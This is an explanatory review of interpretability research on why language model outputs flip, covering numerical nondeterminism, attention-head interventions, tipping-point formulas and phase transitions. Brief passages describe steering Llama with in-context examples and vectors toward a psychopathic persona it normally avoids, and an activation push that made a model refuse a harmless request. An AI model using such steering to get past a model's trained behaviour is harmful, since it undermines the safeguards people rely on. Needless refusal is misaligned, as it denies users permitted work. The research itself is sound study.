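Either a large error or a small lead could satisfy this condition. To find out which mattered, Du and colleagues examined 100 mathematics prompts in TinyLlama, and 59 of them gave different outputs. At the step where the outputs diverged, the median lead was about 0.00001 logits, and the two tokens were exactly tied in 30 cases. In matched cases without a flip, the median lead was about 5.9 logits. The error accumulated over the model's 22 layers did not distinguish the two groups.

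The researchers also tested the explanation by changing how the logits were computed. Multiplying all the logits by a constant had no effect, as expected, because it can't change which logit is largest. Recomputing the final logits in 32-bit precision only at steps where the lead was below 0.001 raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of processor. The gain disappeared when the model processed eight or more prompts together, because errors from earlier layers then dominated.

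One flipped token can change everything after it, since the model continues from its own output. In 24 of the 59 TinyLlama cases, the two outputs had different lengths. More precise arithmetic makes flips much rarer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared runs of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on different hardware and batch settings. More than 90% of the model's outputs diverged in BF16, but only 2.2% did in 32-bit precision.

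Another approach is to make near ties less common. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes training that penalises small leads. The share of outputs that changed with the number of prompts in the batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, while accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The training made near ties rarer, but those that remained were just as easy to flip, since the median lead at the remaining flips was 0.125 logits with or without it.

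### Influence without a flip

The same internal change can alter the answer to one prompt but not another. Huang and Liu (2026) studied this in *When Every Choice Is Correct* with the request "Give me a number between 1 and 30", which has no wrong answer within that range. In one Qwen3-4B prompt, increasing the activation of a single feed-forward neuron just before the answer changed the answer from 17 to 15. Both numbers begin with the token "1", and the researchers stopped the intervention before the model processed that token, so the change must have affected the second digit through what the model had already stored.

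Part of the change's effect passed through attention heads in layer 33. Replacing one head's output restored the answer 17, and so did replacing the outputs of the other heads together. The two replacements contributed similar amounts directly to the lead of 7 over 5, but their final effects differed by 0.119 logits. When the researchers held the later feed-forward outputs fixed, the difference shrank to 0.0025 logits. Later layers had affected the two contributions differently, so adding up direct contributions would not have predicted the final lead exactly.

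Across 18 versions of the request, the same change to the neuron always lowered the logit of 17 relative to that of 15, by a median of 0.28. Huang and Liu estimated each version's new probabilities from the typical response of the other 17 versions. These estimates had 89% less error than assuming no change. They still missed the switch from 17 to 15, because the two answers were nearly tied in that version and a small error was enough to predict the wrong one. On a new prompt, the neuron and the head still influenced the digits in the same directions, but the answer stayed 17 throughout.

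The neuron affects the logit difference in both the first and last prompts, but it flips the answer only in the first, where the logit difference starts closer to zero. Counting flips alone would miss its effect on the last prompt. This is a strong reason to report the logit difference even when the question is about changed answers.

If the logit difference moves regularly, it may be possible to predict where it will cross zero. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this by pushing Llama-3.1-8B towards personas it normally avoids, such as a psychopathic one. The model answered "Yes" or "No" to whether it would say certain statements. The researchers put up to 128 examples of the persona in the prompt and also added a steering vector, a fixed direction associated with the persona, to the residual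 stream. They modelled the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c + k\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $m$ is the strength of the steering vector, and the other quantities are constants fitted to the data. The log-odds play the role of the logit difference between the two answers.

With the invented values $c=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the log-odds without steering are $-6+\sqrt N$. The probability is 2% with 4 examples, 12% with 16, 50% with 36 and 88% with 64. This can look like a sudden change of character on a plot, although each example adds only a little to the log-odds. A steering vector that adds 2 to the log-odds moves the 50% point from 36 examples to 16.

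Bigelow and colleagues predicted these crossings for steering strengths they had held back from the fit, and the predictions correlated with the observed crossings at 0.97. The formula worked only for moderate steering, because very strong vectors no longer had a proportional effect. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many prompts, so the result doesn't establish that the log-odds change smoothly on each prompt. The average would rise smoothly even if individual prompts jumped at different numbers of examples.

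### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

The logit difference sometimes jumps on individual prompts. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tests Qwen2-0.5B on two prompts that differ in their last word. The model predicts "quiet" after "The house at the end of the street was very", and "a" when the last word is "in" instead. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position after the first layer with mixtures of the two prompts' vectors, changing the mixture in 50 small steps.

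When the mixture was mostly one prompt, changing it had little effect on the output. In between, the output and the logit difference between "quiet" and "a" both changed sharply. When the two prompts had similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost in proportion to the mixture. Untrained models also responded almost in proportion, while more training and larger size made the jumps sharper. The researchers saw similar results in several model families, though not in Gemma.

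A flat stretch means that the later layers largely undo a small disturbance. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied this in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They moved activations along circles and measured how far apart nearby points were after several more layers. Between two activations from real text, there was usually a barrier, a stretch where the layers pulled neighbouring points apart more than they did on either side. Artificial activations with matching statistics generally had no barrier between them. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, pushing the activation at one token across a barrier made the model refuse a harmless request.

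The researchers attribute the correction mainly to feed-forward layers. An answer can therefore change abruptly even if no attention head switches on or off, and a part can be important even if changing it slightly barely affects the output.

### Heads at rest

A single head can also be idle on some texts and active on others. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which Guo and colleagues zeroed the outputs of three heads in Llama 2 7B, one at a time. Zeroing a head that was dormant on Wikipedia articles did not change the loss on those articles, but could change it on GitHub code. An unchanged loss is better evidence that a head is idle than attention weights alone, because a head that attends only to the first token may still pass on useful information from that token.

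*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) describes one such head, whose attention varies on code but concentrates on the first token on ordinary text. The paper also proves that softmax attention needs a sink in a simplified task, where the model must act only when a trigger appears. To make almost no errors, a one-layer model must put almost all its attention on a fixed sink at every position without a trigger. In deeper models, at least one layer must do this at some such position.

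Induction heads can go from inactive to active within a single text. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) examined them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. On ordinary text, and on the first copy of a repeated passage, these heads attend to the first token. On the second copy, 84 to 93% of their attention moves to the positions they need to copy from. Heads that always attend to the previous token don't change.

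These experiments compare texts with and without a trigger, so they show two states but don't identify a level at which a head switches. A softmax alone could produce both states. If a sink's score is 5 above a candidate's, the candidate gets 0.7% of the two positions' attention, and the head looks inactive. Raising the candidate's score by 2.5 increases its share to 8%, raising it by 5 to 50%, and by 7.5 to 92%. On an ordinary plot this looks like a switch, but each added unit of score multiplies the ratio of the candidate's weight to the sink's by the same factor, even while the head looks inactive. To find a true switching level, researchers would have to increase the trigger in small steps, as in the dose experiments, and check for a range in which the head doesn't respond at all.

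### A formula for tipping points

An answer can also change late in a long output, because each new token alters the input for the next. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) derives a formula for how many outputs of one kind a model produces before it switches to another. In one example, the model switches from statements that the Earth is round to statements that it is flat.

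The analysis replaces the whole model with one effective attention head that compares and averages vectors without transforming them. The text consists of prompt items $P_i$ followed by $n$ items of type B. The last item is the query, so each item gets attention in proportion to $e^{B\cdot \text{item}/T}$, where $T$ sets how sharp the attention is. The next output is B if the head's averaged vector has a larger dot product with B than with D.

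In the case that leads to a delayed switch, the prompt favours B, but each additional B pushes the average towards D. The switch comes when these pushes outweigh the prompt:

$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i (P_i\cdot B - P_i\cdot D)\,e^{P_i\cdot B/T}}{(B\cdot D - B\cdot B)\,e^{B\cdot B/T}}$$

The result is rounded up to a whole number, with a minimum of zero. For a worked case, take a prompt with one item $A=(0.4,-0.3)$, and let $B=(0.8,0)$, $D=(0.9,0.5)$ and $T=1$. The dot products are $A\cdot B=0.32$, $A\cdot D=0.21$, $B\cdot B=0.64$ and $B\cdot D=0.72$, so

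$$n^* = \frac{0.11\,e^{0.32}}{0.08\,e^{0.64}} \approx 0.998$$

This rounds up to 1, so the model produces one B and then switches to D. Changing the second coordinate of $D$ from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the result to 1.03, which rounds up to 2, so the model produces two Bs before switching. As in the example with two heads, the output changes abruptly when a smoothly varying quantity crosses zero.

Adding items to the prompt can change when the output switches from B to D. If the prompt contains $A$ twice, the formula gives two outputs of B before the switch. Adding two items $C=(0.2,0.2)$, which favour D, reduces this to one, while adding two items $C=(-0.2,-0.2)$ instead raises it to four.

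A delayed switch requires $B\cdot D$ to be greater than $B\cdot B$. This can't happen if B and D are equally long, because no vector of the same length has a larger dot product with B than B itself. The formula therefore depends on differences in length as well as meaning, and models change the lengths of their vectors in normalisation layers.

### How well the formula predicts real models

Two earlier papers compared versions of the formula with simulated attention heads. In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), the formula gave a switch after 10 outputs, exactly as in the simulation. *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (2025) reports that the formula and simulation always agree for a basic attention head. These matches confirm the algebra, but they don't show whether a full language model behaves like one head.

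Johnson and Huo tested that with six models of 124 to 410 million parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. For each topic, they represented B and D by averaging the vectors of six phrases each, taken from the model's second-to-last layer. Excluding factual controls, there were 18 combinations of model and prompt. They set aside two as too close to call, and the formula correctly predicted whether the switch was immediate or delayed in 15 of the other 16. Over all 18, they credit it with 16 correct, compared with 13 for always predicting an immediate switch.

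The advantage over that simple rule is only three cases. Johnson and Huo's significance tests compare the results with a coin toss, which is a much weaker baseline here. Even if the cases were independent, a method with a 13 in 18 chance of being right each time would get at least 16 right about 9% of the time. They are not fully independent, because the same few prompts recur across related models.

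The prediction and the token-level observation also appear to use the same test for an immediate switch, which is whether the prompt plus one generated token has a larger dot product with D than with B. If so, they will agree almost automatically on immediate switches, which make up most of the cases.

A separate check based on the meaning of 704 generated sentences avoids this problem. In 16 of 18 cases, it agreed with the token-level measure on whether D appeared. Both disagreements involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" contains words close to D, but its meaning belongs with B.

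Using one effective head is a drastic simplification that leaves out opposition between heads and the learned matrices that determine what heads read and write. The tests restore some of this complexity because the vectors for A, B and D come from late in the full model. Vectors from the first layer gave wrong predictions. The results may therefore show that late vectors contain information about what the model will say next, without showing that competition for attention in one head causes the switch.

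Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extended the theory to any number of layers in July 2026. They describe the earlier one-head model as a limiting case with "massive over-simplifications". The extended theory tracks how much of the original prompt remains in the vector at the last position. The output switches from B to D when this share falls to

$$\frac{B\cdot(D-B)}{(A-B)\cdot(B-D)}$$

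With the vectors above, the critical share is 0.4211. In the one-head model, the prompt's share after a single B is 0.4207, just low enough for D to win. In the multilayer version, each added layer carries more of the prompt forward, so the switch comes later. In the main example, attention becomes concentrated on single positions, and the delay levels off after the first few layers.

This derivation still has one head per layer and leaves out learned matrices, feed-forward layers and normalisation. In a separate demonstration, GPT-2 without its feed-forward layers and normalisation still switched to repeated output, although the words changed. This suggests that attention alone can produce a switch, but doesn't establish that it causes the switch in the complete model.

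The new tests added Pythia-12B, bringing the total to seven models and 21 combinations of model and topic. In 19 of them, the theory was right about whether the switch was immediate or delayed. This extends the result to a much larger model, but the tests reuse the six phrases for each kind of content and the overlapping definition of an immediate switch. A more demanding test would predict the exact number of outputs across many delayed switches, then change the attention inside the model and check whether the switch moves as the formula predicts.

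### The sudden learning of a copying head

The abilities that make heads compete can also appear abruptly. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of how a head learns to attend to the previous token and copy it. Induction heads, including those in the IOI task, depend on an earlier head of this kind.

The theory distinguishes three ways a behaviour can appear as training data grows. In a first-order phase transition, the best solution jumps from one kind to another. In a second-order phase transition, a quantity stays at zero up to a definite point and then grows continuously. In a crossover, the change may be fast but has no definite starting point. A steep learning curve alone isn't enough to tell which of the three has occurred.

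Lavie and colleagues analysed a network with one attention head and random sequences of tokens. Two numbers describe the head's attention, one for how evenly it spreads over the whole sequence and one for how strongly it picks out the previous token. The theory assigns each combination of these two numbers a penalty based on how well it fits the data and how large the weights must be. The best solution has the lowest penalty.

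Suppose that even attention has a penalty of 10, while copying has a penalty of $12 - P/150$ after training on $P$ sequences. The penalty for copying falls steadily, but the best solution switches abruptly from even attention to copying when $P$ passes 300. With softmax attention, the researchers found a first-order transition like this near 300 sequences, where the head went from spreading its attention evenly to copying and the loss dropped abruptly.

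With linear attention, which uses the scores themselves as weights instead of applying a softmax, the head first underwent a second-order transition in which it began to use the whole sequence. As the training data increased further, the head shifted from spreading its attention evenly to the copying pattern in a gradual crossover.

The softmax may explain this. In a sequence of 25 tokens, a score lead of 1 gives the right token only 10% of the attention, a lead of 3.2 gives it half, and a lead of 5 gives it 86%. The penalty for large weights grows roughly with the square of the lead, so a half-formed copying pattern adds to the penalty while putting little more attention on the right token. There can then be two good solutions with worse ones between them.

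Lavie and colleagues also trained networks with Adam, a standard method, and measured both attention patterns while varying the amount of data, sequence length and vocabulary size. The transition moved as the theory predicted. For softmax attention with a fixed vocabulary, the amount of data needed grows roughly as $L\ln^2 L$ for sequences of length $L$. For copying with linear attention, it grows as $L^{3/2}$. All the softmax networks reached the solution the theory ranks best, so the evidence for two competing solutions comes from the match between theory and measurement, not from networks that got stuck in the worse solution.

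Lavie and colleagues argue that observable quantities give no warning before a first-order transition. That would make it hard to notice that a model is about to acquire an ability. But they varied the amount of data across separately trained networks, while reports of induction heads appearing suddenly usually come from tracking one model during training. Their theory also covers only a single layer trained with the correct copy as its target, whereas language models learn by predicting the next token. They suggest studying a two-layer transformer next, since combining the copying head with an induction head could change the type of transition.
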